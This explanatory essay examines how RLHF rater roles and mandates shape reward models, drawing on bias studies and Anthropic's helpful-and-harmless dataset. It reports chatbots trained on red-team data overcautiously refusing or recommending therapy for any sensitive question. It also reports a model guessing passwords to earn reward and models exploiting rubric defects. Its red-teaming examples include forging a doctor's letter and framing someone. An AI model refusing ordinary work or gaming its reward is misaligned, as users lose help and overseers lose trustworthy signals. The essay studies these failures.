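# Whose Judgment Becomes the Reward When Human Raters Have Opposing Mandates

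## How a person's rating becomes a reward, and what a mandate is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but also the bad habits in those documents. Developers then ask people, called raters, to compare, score or classify the model's responses, and use these judgments to shift the model towards responses that people prefer. Developers also use similar judgments to test the finished model and decide whether to release it.

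Raters are given different jobs. A company may pay one person to find requests that make a model give dangerous advice, and another to reward the most helpful answer. A patients' organisation might send a rater to speak for patients, and an insurer might send one to protect its own interests. These raters may give the same response opposite labels even when each does the job properly. Because training produces a single model, one side's labels come to count for more than the other's, possibly without anyone having decided that they should.

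### One comparison, from choice to score

Suppose a user writes that a health insurer has refused to pay for an MRI, and asks what to do. The model produces two responses. Response A explains how an appeal works and drafts a letter arguing that the scan was medically necessary. Response B explains that coverage depends on the policy, suggests checking the refusal letter for the reason, and gives the insurer's helpline. A rater reads both and picks A. That choice is a comparison, a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose.

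Developers collect comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, that developers fall back on preferences when there is no right answer to check against. The design of the rating form also affects the label. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference and no tie, while the public comparison site LMArena used five with a tie in the middle. Most developers then reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected", so the record is the same whether a rater found A slightly better or found B appalling.

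Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the rest of the process in its simplest form. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer first combines their answers, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

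P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change it. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If A scores 1 point higher, raters are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88%.

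Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The penalty for each comparison is -ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores one point above B and the rater chooses A, the penalty is 0.31. If A scores one point below B, the penalty for the same choice is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong, because less probable choices produce larger corrections. If a hundred raters judged the MRI pair and 73 picked A, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be almost exactly 1.

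Different groups of raters can produce that same gap. It could come from a hundred similar people who each lean mildly towards A, or from 73 people who are certain of A and 27 who are certain of B. When the raters include opposed groups, the ranking comes to resemble a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. The formula also assumes one consistent scale, so if A beats B by a point and B beats C by a point, A must beat C by two. Lambert points out that real preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular when the choices are complex. On Lambert's account, the single score also reflects the rater's psychology and culture, and even the interface.

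In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. No rater has seen these responses, but a rater's choice about a refused scan can affect what the model tells someone about a refused prescription. To stop the model from drifting into odd text that scores well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved.

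The size of β matters a good deal to raters whose preferred answer gets the lower reward. At the optimum of this objective, a one-point reward gap multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A preference shared by 73% of raters can therefore produce a model that almost never gives the other answer. Real training stops short of the optimum but pushes the model in this direction.

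Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself, scoring each response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since the start of training.

### How much of the grading AI now does

By 2026, much of the reward in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, comes from programs and AI graders rather than from a person choosing between two responses. Developers use a program when it can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. For open-ended tasks, many now have an AI model grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao write this reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the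 two dominant forms of supervision in domains where answers can't be verified.

Among recent laboratory documents, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, describes the largest departure from the conventional reward model, which DeepSeek dropped altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, its engineers prepared rubrics and had the language model itself grade responses, training it to judge and to answer at the same time. The company reports better results from what it calls a "minimal" set of human labels. If the set is that small, most of the human judgment in that part of the training presumably enters through the rubrics.

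Other developers still list human comparisons among their training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". According to the card, the graders in reinforcement learning may be language models or fixed rules. Mowshowitz's review of the next version's card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful change in the summary of training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers the previous generation of Google's models, lists both human-preference data and reinforcement-learning data. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the reward comes from each source. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training.

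People still do more of the work of deciding what counts as a good grade. They write the rubrics, although AI is starting to do this too. *Rubricon* (2026) tested rubrics that a model had generated and refined. It trained one copy of a small language model on 1,204 health questions with these rubrics, and another copy with rubrics from a rival automatic method. On 500 further questions, the copy trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint. However, human experts had written the rubrics used to score this test. The same AI model also did the grading in both training and testing, so any systematic error in its grading would have gone unnoticed. Errors in a rubric are serious because, as *RubricCraft* (2026) observes, a model learns to aim at the rubric's defects once the rubric serves as a reward.

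People also set reference labels, the answers a developer treats as correct when checking raters or AI graders, and they catch faulty rewards. During the training of Mythos 5.1, manual reviewers at Anthropic found computer tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password. The automatic reward favoured runs in which the model guessed one. An audit then found that about half of the company's computer-use tasks either encouraged some form of cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic temporarily excluded those tasks from future training runs.

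Release testing uses both human and model graders. To assess Mythos 5.1's alignment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, reviewed many with the help of models, and had experts read hundreds by hand. Outside evaluators also test the company's models, and their findings inform the decision to launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes human attackers working alongside an automated one, GPT-Red. OpenAI also measures two opposite failures before release: handling harmful requests unsafely and refusing legitimate ones.

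### What a mandate is

A rater's mandate is what the job requires: the instructions, what the job rewards or penalises, and the side or interest the rater serves.

The instructions are the part that raters see most directly. Lambert describes how a laboratory and its data vendor agree on detailed guidance for each task, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022 and later deleted them. Small changes in wording can change what raters are being asked to judge. In Coyne's examples, raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" should give the company's view, while raters asked whether most people would find an output offensive should report what the public thinks. Coyne also asks the broader question of whether raters are there to extend the developer's judgment, supply evidence or exercise their own authority.

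The rewards and penalties raters face can conflict with their written instructions. Developers may check raters against reference labels, or drop those who give too many unexpected answers. A rater who knows this has a reason to give the expected answer even where the guidelines ask for an honest opinion. The penalties can be larger outside the laboratory, where a compliance reviewer who approves a bad document may be held personally responsible for it.

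The side served is the person, group or institution on whose behalf the rater judges. The instructions don't have to mention it. An insurer's employee and a patient's representative could both be told to "choose the more accurate reply" and still know which side they serve. A mandate also differs from a personal opinion, since a rater can like response A and still reject it because the job requires that.

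Four roles recur in the training and testing of AI models.

| Role | Question the rater answers | Mistake that brings blame |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Does this response advance the interest of the person, group or cause I represent? | Accepting a response that costs them something they could have had |
| Gatekeeper | Should the institution allow this output or release? | Letting through something that it should have stopped |
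| Red-teamer | Can I make the model behave badly, and where does it do so? | Missing a failure that someone else finds later |
| Helpfulness rater | Which answer is more useful for this ordinary request? | Picking an evasive or useless answer over one that does the job |

The roles probably differ more in the right-hand column than in the middle one. Every grader makes two kinds of error, accepting what is bad and rejecting what is good, and people in each of these jobs are blamed mostly for one of them. A gatekeeper who blocks a harmless response, for example, may never hear about it again. A job can also combine roles. Anthropic's list has no counterpart to the advocate, but its three tasks correspond roughly to the helpfulness rater, the gatekeeper and the red-teamer, and one worker could do all three in a week.

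Suppose two raters judge response A, which drafts an appeal letter for the user whose scan was refused. A patient advocate approves it because appeals have deadlines, the patient may not know that an appeal is possible, and the letter is something the patient can send today. A rater who reviews customer communications for the insurer rejects it because the letter asserts that the scan was medically necessary, though the model has seen neither the medical records nor the policy, and because a customer might later quote the text back at the company. Each rater can accept the other's facts and still disagree about which mistake is worse, a patient giving up a valid claim or an unfounded statement going out under the insurer's name.

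Replacing both raters with a rubric would shift this disagreement to how the rubric's criteria are weighted. For example, a rubric might have two criteria, help with contesting the refusal and restraint about unknown facts. Response A scores 1 on help and 0.2 on restraint; response B scores 0.3 and 1. If the advocate sets the weights at 0.7 for help and 0.3 for restraint, A wins by 0.76 to 0.51. If the reviewer swaps the weights, B wins by 0.79 to 0.44. The numbers are made up, but the weighted sum is the one Shan and Shao describe. An AI grader could apply either version flawlessly, but it would receive only the instructions, and the incentives and loyalties behind them would be those of whoever wrote them.

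Preference datasets usually record a rater's choice but not the rater's role, even in some newer methods that use human comparisons to train a model to write rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), each training record consists of a query, the report that raters preferred and the report they rejected. If the advocate and the reviewer both judged the MRI pair for such a dataset, it would gain two records, one with A as the winner and one with B. Their mandates would be hidden context, which affects the labels but never reaches the reward model, so the two records would look just like those of one careless rater who chose differently each time.

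## How a job role changes the label a rater gives

The advocate and the insurer's reviewer in the MRI example disagree because the example was written that way. Real gatekeepers might label much as advocates do, or the two groups might differ only because cautious people apply for gatekeeping jobs. To find out whether the job itself changes the label, a researcher has to give similar people different jobs and the same material. Several experiments do this for one part of a mandate at a time, though most are from outside AI.

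### The question asked

A gatekeeper usually decides whether something breaks a rule. Dataset builders often use a cheaper method, in which they ask people whether certain facts are present and then apply the rule by formula. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different answers, although logically they should agree.

The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each of these four simple codes banned three features. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 images or snippets of text and had workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk label them under two conditions, collecting 20 labels per item in each. People in the first condition never saw the code and answered three factual questions, such as whether a meal was high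 in sugar. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three features. People in the second condition read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and picked the features that justified their decision.

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two conditions led to significantly different labels for 37.8% of individual meals, compared with 3.5% of comments. Among meals that people already disagreed about a lot, 63% received significantly different labels.

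To test whether the second group's labels differed because they knew more about the judgment's purpose, the researchers told a third group the setting (for example, that the clothes should suit an office or school) but not the rule. This group's labels still differed from those of people judging violations, and for meals and pets, the extra context made no significant difference. Carelessness could explain some of the gap, since three questions give a careless worker three chances to trigger a violation, but it explains less well why people judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

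Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong finding of violation may harm somebody, whereas a wrong answer about a fact misdescribes the world. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, professional gatekeepers may not lean toward leniency, because their employers blame them mainly for what they let through, and the Mechanical Turk workers in the study faced no such blame.

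The difference carried over into models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating people's direct judgments of violation as correct. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often misclassified acceptable items as violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.54%, while moving to a larger model improved it by 2.12%. Part of this follows from treating direct judgments as correct, since a model trained on them would presumably do worse if tested against factual labels. Still, a developer who wants a model to enforce a rule has good reason to test it against direct judgments.

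Rubric grading resembles the factual condition because a formula turns separate scores into the verdict. A compliance reviewer might tick "states a medical fact without evidence" for response A but, if asked directly, allow the letter to go out. Balagopalan and colleagues did not study rubrics or AI graders, so it is an open question whether the gap appears there too.

Instructions can also invite or forbid the rater's own opinion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the second group's question with only a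 short definition.

Average agreement was 74% in the first group, 94% in the second and 73% in the third. Raw percentages flatter raters when one label is common, so the researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of inter-rater reliability, meaning how far raters agree on the same items after a correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

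A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. From the kappa formula, chance agreement in the first group was about 67%, which implies that the more common label got roughly 80% of the votes. In the second group, the more common label got about 83%. If it was the same label both times, the guidelines hardly changed how many posts people flagged, but mostly got them to flag the same ones.

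The second group agreed on the view of whoever wrote the guidelines. Two teams with opposed guidelines could each reach a kappa of 0.78 among themselves and still disagree with each other throughout. The short definition had almost no effect. People who had only that definition disagreed about the same sorts of posts as people invited to give their own opinion, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. An employer who wants raters to apply a company's position therefore probably needs to explain it at length.

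Labels that move this easily may not express settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an answer on the spot from cues in the context, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A role would be a strong cue for a rater with no firm view, because the rater can infer from it which answer is expected in that job.

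### The side served

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert to assess the same person. Professional ethics require these experts to ignore who hired them, but their scores still differ. Experts commonly use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a clinician rates psychopathic traits and 30 is the usual threshold for psychopathy. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports that in real cases, prosecution experts gave the same individuals an average score of about 24, compared with about 18 from defence experts.

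However, lawyers choose their experts, and a prosecutor may well know which psychologists tend to give high scores. As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) points out, studies of real cases can reveal partiality but not its source.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested experts whom no lawyer had chosen. They offered 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the PCL-R and in the Static-99, a more structured scale for the risk of reoffending. Some weeks later, 108 of them came back to score offenders' files for $100 each. A retired lawyer gave them a 15-minute talk, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. In reality there was no case, and everyone scored the same three main files. Only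 four people guessed the deception, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. The researchers compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, as if the two were meeting in court. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time. The Static-99 showed a similar but smaller gap, perhaps because scoring it requires less judgment.

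The largest effect size was d = 0.85, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

This is the strongest causal evidence that the side a professional works for affects their judgment, because each expert was told at random that they were working for one side or the other. Severe and lenient experts should therefore have ended up in both groups in similar numbers. Both groups also had the same training, files and fee, so they differed only in which side they thought they were on and what that side's lawyer told them.

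The experts also seem to have been sincere. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in the field try to be objective, and not every expert in the study showed the bias. When the researchers sent participants the results, people in the public sector thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts suspected younger ones. A developer would probably not learn much by asking raters whether their employer's interests affect their labels.

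Later attempts to produce the effect have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 German psychologists and psychology students to one of three clients: the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Every participant read the same ambiguous file about an allegation of child sexual abuse and rated its credibility from 0 to 100. In the group that used standard methods, participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer gave the highest ratings and those working for the defence gave the lowest. Across the whole study, however, the differences between clients were not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

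Participants did differ by role in which evidence they called most important. On a scale from -1 (all of it favouring the defence) to +1 (all of it favouring the victim's side), people working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than people working for the victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). Filling in a matrix of competing hypotheses, which Otzipka and Volbert hoped would reduce the bias, had no significant effect.

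The sample was smaller than planned. German experts also learn to reject every innocent explanation before they call a statement credible, which may have kept all the ratings low. Otzipka and Volbert review two earlier studies that used the same letters from fictional clients, and only one of the studies induced the bias. So being on one side can affect which facts a person dwells on without clearly changing the final score. A preference dataset that records only the final choice would miss that influence.

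It is hard to guess whether Murrie's effect would be larger or smaller among AI raters, so its size should not be applied to them. Forensic experts spend a long time on a few files, on which someone's liberty may depend, and they know who the opponent is. A rater may compare dozens of chatbot answers in a day and may not know whose interests the project serves. On the other hand, the PCL-R has a manual, training courses and published norms, and the experts in the study had just been taught to use it. A question such as "Which answer is better?" leaves far more room for the rater's loyalties to affect the judgment. An advocate's job also openly calls for taking a side, while the experts were supposed to be neutral.

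### Commitment to a cause

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, found that workers on CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks, flagged many more tweets as racist or sexist than feminist and anti-racism activists did. Both groups labelled the same 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither.

| Label | Activists | Majority of crowdworkers | Crowdworkers when unanimous |
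|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 1.41% | 5.80% | 0.69% |
| Sexism | 13.08% | 19.00% | 14.02% |
| Both | 0.70% | 1.50% | 0.11% |
| Neither | 84.19% | 71.94% | 85.15% |

The crowdworkers, by majority vote, flagged about 26% of the tweets, compared with 15% for the activists, and found racism about four times as often. Chance-corrected agreement between the activists and the crowd majority was only 0.34. It rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous, many of which were presumably easy cases.

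Waseem attributes the difference to the activists' theoretical and practical knowledge of hate speech, which may have made them better at telling an offensive word from a hateful message. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of commitment, because it didn't assign people to the groups at random. The procedures also differed. Activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowdworkers then received only the tweets the activists had labelled. Waseem describes tests for the activists to apply, but doesn't say that the crowdworkers received them.

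Classifiers trained on the activists' labels reached a best F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 91.6, compared with about 86.5 for the crowd's labels. This is weaker support for the activists' judgment than the gap suggests, because Waseem tested each classifier on labels from the same group that supplied its training labels. The higher score therefore shows that the activists' labels were easier to predict, and part of the advantage comes from their larger share of "neither" labels.

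*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allows a similar comparison for trust and safety experts, whose profession is to enforce a platform's content rules. It contains safety labels for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. A trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and 104 Americans of varied age and ethnicity labelled all 350. As in Waseem's study, people chose their roles, so any gap between the two sets of labels could reflect training, employer or temperament as well as the job. The researchers also picked a balanced mix of conversations already labelled safe and unsafe, so the rate of disagreement in this set would not describe ordinary chatbot use.

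Waseem's result is still a reason not to guess from people's roles which way they will disagree. The activists labeled more leniently than the crowd, even though their politics were stricter. A company that recruited campaigners to catch more hate speech might catch less, and perhaps make fewer false accusations.

### Beliefs about the system

Raters in different jobs see different behavior from a model. A red-teamer spends the week looking for its failures, while a helpfulness rater may mostly see it answer routine questions well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated self-driving car to test whether such impressions affect preferences.

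The study randomly assigned 259 people, recruited online, to one of three conditions. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, knowing that their preferences would help improve the car. All of these clips showed legal driving. In each pair, one clip was faster but left less room for error, and the other was slower and more cautious.

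After quality checks and some balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is.

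The evidence is fairly thin. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on hesitant answers could be larger or smaller. Even so, the two groups judged the same kind of clips differently after watching a single video.

Dandekar and colleagues explain the result with a variant of the formula used in reward modelling:

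P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(-α(V(1) - V(2))))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with α setting how consistently the rater picks the higher value. Here, though, V measures how good the actions in a clip are given what the rater believes the car will do next. Driving close to a cliff edge scores well if the rater trusts the car to steer and badly if the rater expects it to swerve. Two raters with the same goals but different beliefs can therefore prefer different clips, which makes the rater's belief part of the hidden context.

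Raters' wrong beliefs can make the trained system worse. The researchers simulated raters who guided an agent across a grid with cliffs, where the agent made some of its moves at random. When the random-move setting was 0.5, raters who assumed perfect control produced an average score of -8.45, while raters who assumed the correct level of error produced -7.36. When the setting was 0.1, however, assuming perfect control gave better results than assuming the correct level of error.

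The damage also has a proven limit under simplified conditions, including that raters never make a slip. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 - γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.99, that limit is a hundred times the original misjudgment. In this worst case, one mistaken belief could matter well beyond the clip the rater was judging.

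A driving clip stops partway through a journey, so the rater has to imagine what follows, whereas a chatbot's written answer is usually complete. The rater's beliefs about the model could still matter when the rater cannot check the content. A reviewer who has repeatedly caught a model inventing policy clauses may distrust the confident appeal letter in response A and choose the more guarded response B. A colleague who has seen only good letters from the model may choose A, even though both reviewers want the patient to get accurate help.

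### The experiment that is still missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to opposed roles and had them rate the same AI outputs, though some recent work comes close. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which was built from two different rater tasks. Ten of the raters judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmlessness in others. But the study aimed to simulate individual raters' judgments, and no rater had to take a side.

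*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) randomly assigned people to different training before they compared paths through a small grid world. The experiment had only ten people per condition, and the training taught different ways of evaluating a path rather than loyalty to different interests.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the closest match in design, used an AI model as the rater. It asked the model which of two business models was more likely to succeed, changing only the role in the prompt. The model's choices as an environmental activist differed by 85 percentage points from its choices as the startup's founder, and by 69 points from its choices as an investor. The founder and investor roles differed by 16 points. The question supposedly asked for a prediction, on which an activist and an investor could easily agree. A model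 told to play an activist may be acting out a stereotype, so these figures are weak evidence about real activists. But a developer who adds a role to an AI grader's prompt could change the reward a great deal with that single phrase.

A proper test with people would need a few hundred pairs of responses, including some like the MRI pair, where each answer has a reasonable case. The researchers would recruit people who could plausibly do any of the jobs and randomly assign each one to be an advocate, a gatekeeper, a red-teamer, a helpfulness rater or a neutral judge. Everyone would rate the same pairs. Half of each group would answer an identical question, so that any difference between roles came from whom the raters serve and which mistakes they are blamed for. The other half would use the normal instructions for their role, which would show how much the wording adds. Raters would also see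 some pairs twice, to measure how often they disagree with their own earlier ratings.

If the effect were a third of the largest one that Murrie and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 200 raters in each of two roles to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them. The researchers could then train a separate reward model on each role's labels and count how often the models ranked new responses differently. That would show whether the disagreement carries over to the trained models, as it did for the classifiers of Balagopalan and colleagues.

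Making the roles real would be the hardest part. Volunteers pretending to work for an insurer for an afternoon might overact, or might not care enough to change their answers. Working compliance reviewers and patient advocates would be more convincing, especially if they believed that a real client had hired them. That would mean deceiving them, as Murrie and Boccaccini deceived their experts, and the deception may not work many times. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that people in the field would probably never believe the team again.

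## How red-teamers and helpfulness raters built one dataset

The best documented case of opposed roles feeding one reward model is a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how some raters asked a chatbot for ordinary help and picked its more useful replies, while others tried to make it behave badly and picked its worse ones. Later that year, the company replaced this way of collecting the second set of labels with a method that took them from an AI model. The original data stayed in use for longer, and Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 200 models trained on it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

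The raters were not randomly assigned to roles, so the dataset can't replace an experiment. However, Anthropic often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task because red-teaming content could be upsetting, so some people probably did both jobs. This makes it slightly less likely that the two sets of labels differ only because different sorts of people produced them.

### Picking the worse reply

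Helpfulness raters could ask the chatbot for anything that involved text, such as an answer, an edit or a plan. At each turn the chatbot gave two replies, and the rater picked the more helpful and honest one. Red-teamers used almost the same interface, but they tried to get help with a harmful plan, such as a bank robbery, or to provoke offensive language. They picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

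A reward model has to give better replies higher scores, so the developers reversed the red-teamers' choices. Suppose a red-teamer asks the chatbot to forge a doctor's letter so that an insurer will pay for an MRI. Reply C writes the letter, and reply D is "I don't understand the question." The red-teamer picks C, and the developers label D as the better reply. If 73% of red-teamers would pick C, D scores about one point higher than C under the Bradley–Terry formula, although D neither helps the user nor explains what is wrong with the request.

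Bai and colleagues chose this design so that red-teamers could exploit the chatbot as fully as possible, which suited the company's separate research on harmful outputs. In early versions, red-teamers had to provoke bad behavior and then pick the least harmful reply. Some found these conflicting goals confusing and made errors, so the final design gave red-teamers the same goal throughout.

The reply that a rater picked also became part of the conversation, which typically ran to about four comparisons. Helpfulness raters therefore moved their conversations towards better replies while red-teamers moved theirs towards worse ones. In the example, the chatbot has forged the letter before the second turn begins. If the red-teamer then asks for a convincing signature, the chatbot writes both new replies with that forgery in the conversation as a bad example. By the fourth turn, both replies may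 be forgeries, and training would treat the less thorough one as the good reply.

### Who supplied the labels

Anthropic collected the data in three batches, using better chatbots as the project went on. The first chatbot was a language model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which the company had trained to act as if it had been prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Batch | Chatbot that raters talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
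|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The first model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The first model, with an early reward model choosing the best of usually 16 drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Red-teamers and helpfulness raters contributed almost equal shares of the base batch, but about 73% of the comparisons across all three batches came from the helpfulness task. About 95% of the red-teamers' labels concern the earliest chatbot, so they provide little evidence of how a better one responds to an attack.

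Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 workers on Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data. Staff decided whom to keep by reading the workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They didn't select workers for agreement with anyone else's labels.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Random choices between two replies would agree about half the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The figure measures agreement between workers and their employer, not between red-teamers and helpfulness raters, but it still suggests that many of these labels would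 have been different if someone else had given them.

### Why refusing was easy to learn

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the red-teaming comparisons, and the reverse was also true. Training on random labels would have given about 50% accuracy. To score well below that, a model must have learned a preference that led to wrong predictions on the other set, such as favoring a full answer over a refusal.

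Models trained on both sets could learn from both, and larger models lost less accuracy in doing so. When the researchers gave the red-teaming comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply accordingly.

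The prompts make this possible, since requests for recipes differ from questions about how to rob a bank. The researchers trained a detector only on helpfulness data and used it to score how unusual other conversations looked. Given one red-teaming example and one helpfulness example, it would rank the red-teaming one as more unusual about 85% of the time, and about 94% after seeing ten harmful prompts. The rater's role was hidden context here, but the reward model could often infer it from the prompt. The prompt would provide no such clue in the original MRI example, where the patient advocate and the insurer's reviewer judge the same innocent question.

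Guessing is harder when an innocent request touches on something sensitive. Earlier in the project, many of the trained chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues trace this to a difference in difficulty. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, a chatbot only had to recognize that the request was harmful and say something like "I can't answer that." To score well on a helpfulness prompt, it had to do the task. When the researchers tracked the two scores separately during reinforcement learning, the harmlessness score reached the extreme top of the range found in the red-teaming data, while the helpfulness score stayed within its ordinary range. The chatbot had been trained too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness.

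More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have fixed this. If a flat refusal is the least harmful reply available, a model that already refuses has nothing more to learn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Their data had few examples of this behavior, especially after the first turn, because red-teamers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply.

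To address the problem, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, without changing any red-teamer's label. They say this partly worked. By adjusting the balance, they report, they could produce a chatbot that avoided almost every sensitive topic or one that nearly always engaged. Here, the developers' choice of data mixture largely decided which role prevailed. They advised others to have raters pick the better reply in both tasks, and planned to do the same.

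### What the "harmless" replies contained

Chehbouni and colleagues later read about 4,200 of the replies that the dataset treats as harmless, a random tenth of them. They accepted the workers' idea of harm and checked only whether the chatbot had properly declined to go along with the attack.

| Verdict | Share | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice |
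| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question, misunderstood it or asked for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions |

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The reply preferred as less harmful asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The comparison records only which reply was less harmful, so this pair has the same form in training as one that sets a good refusal against a dangerous answer.

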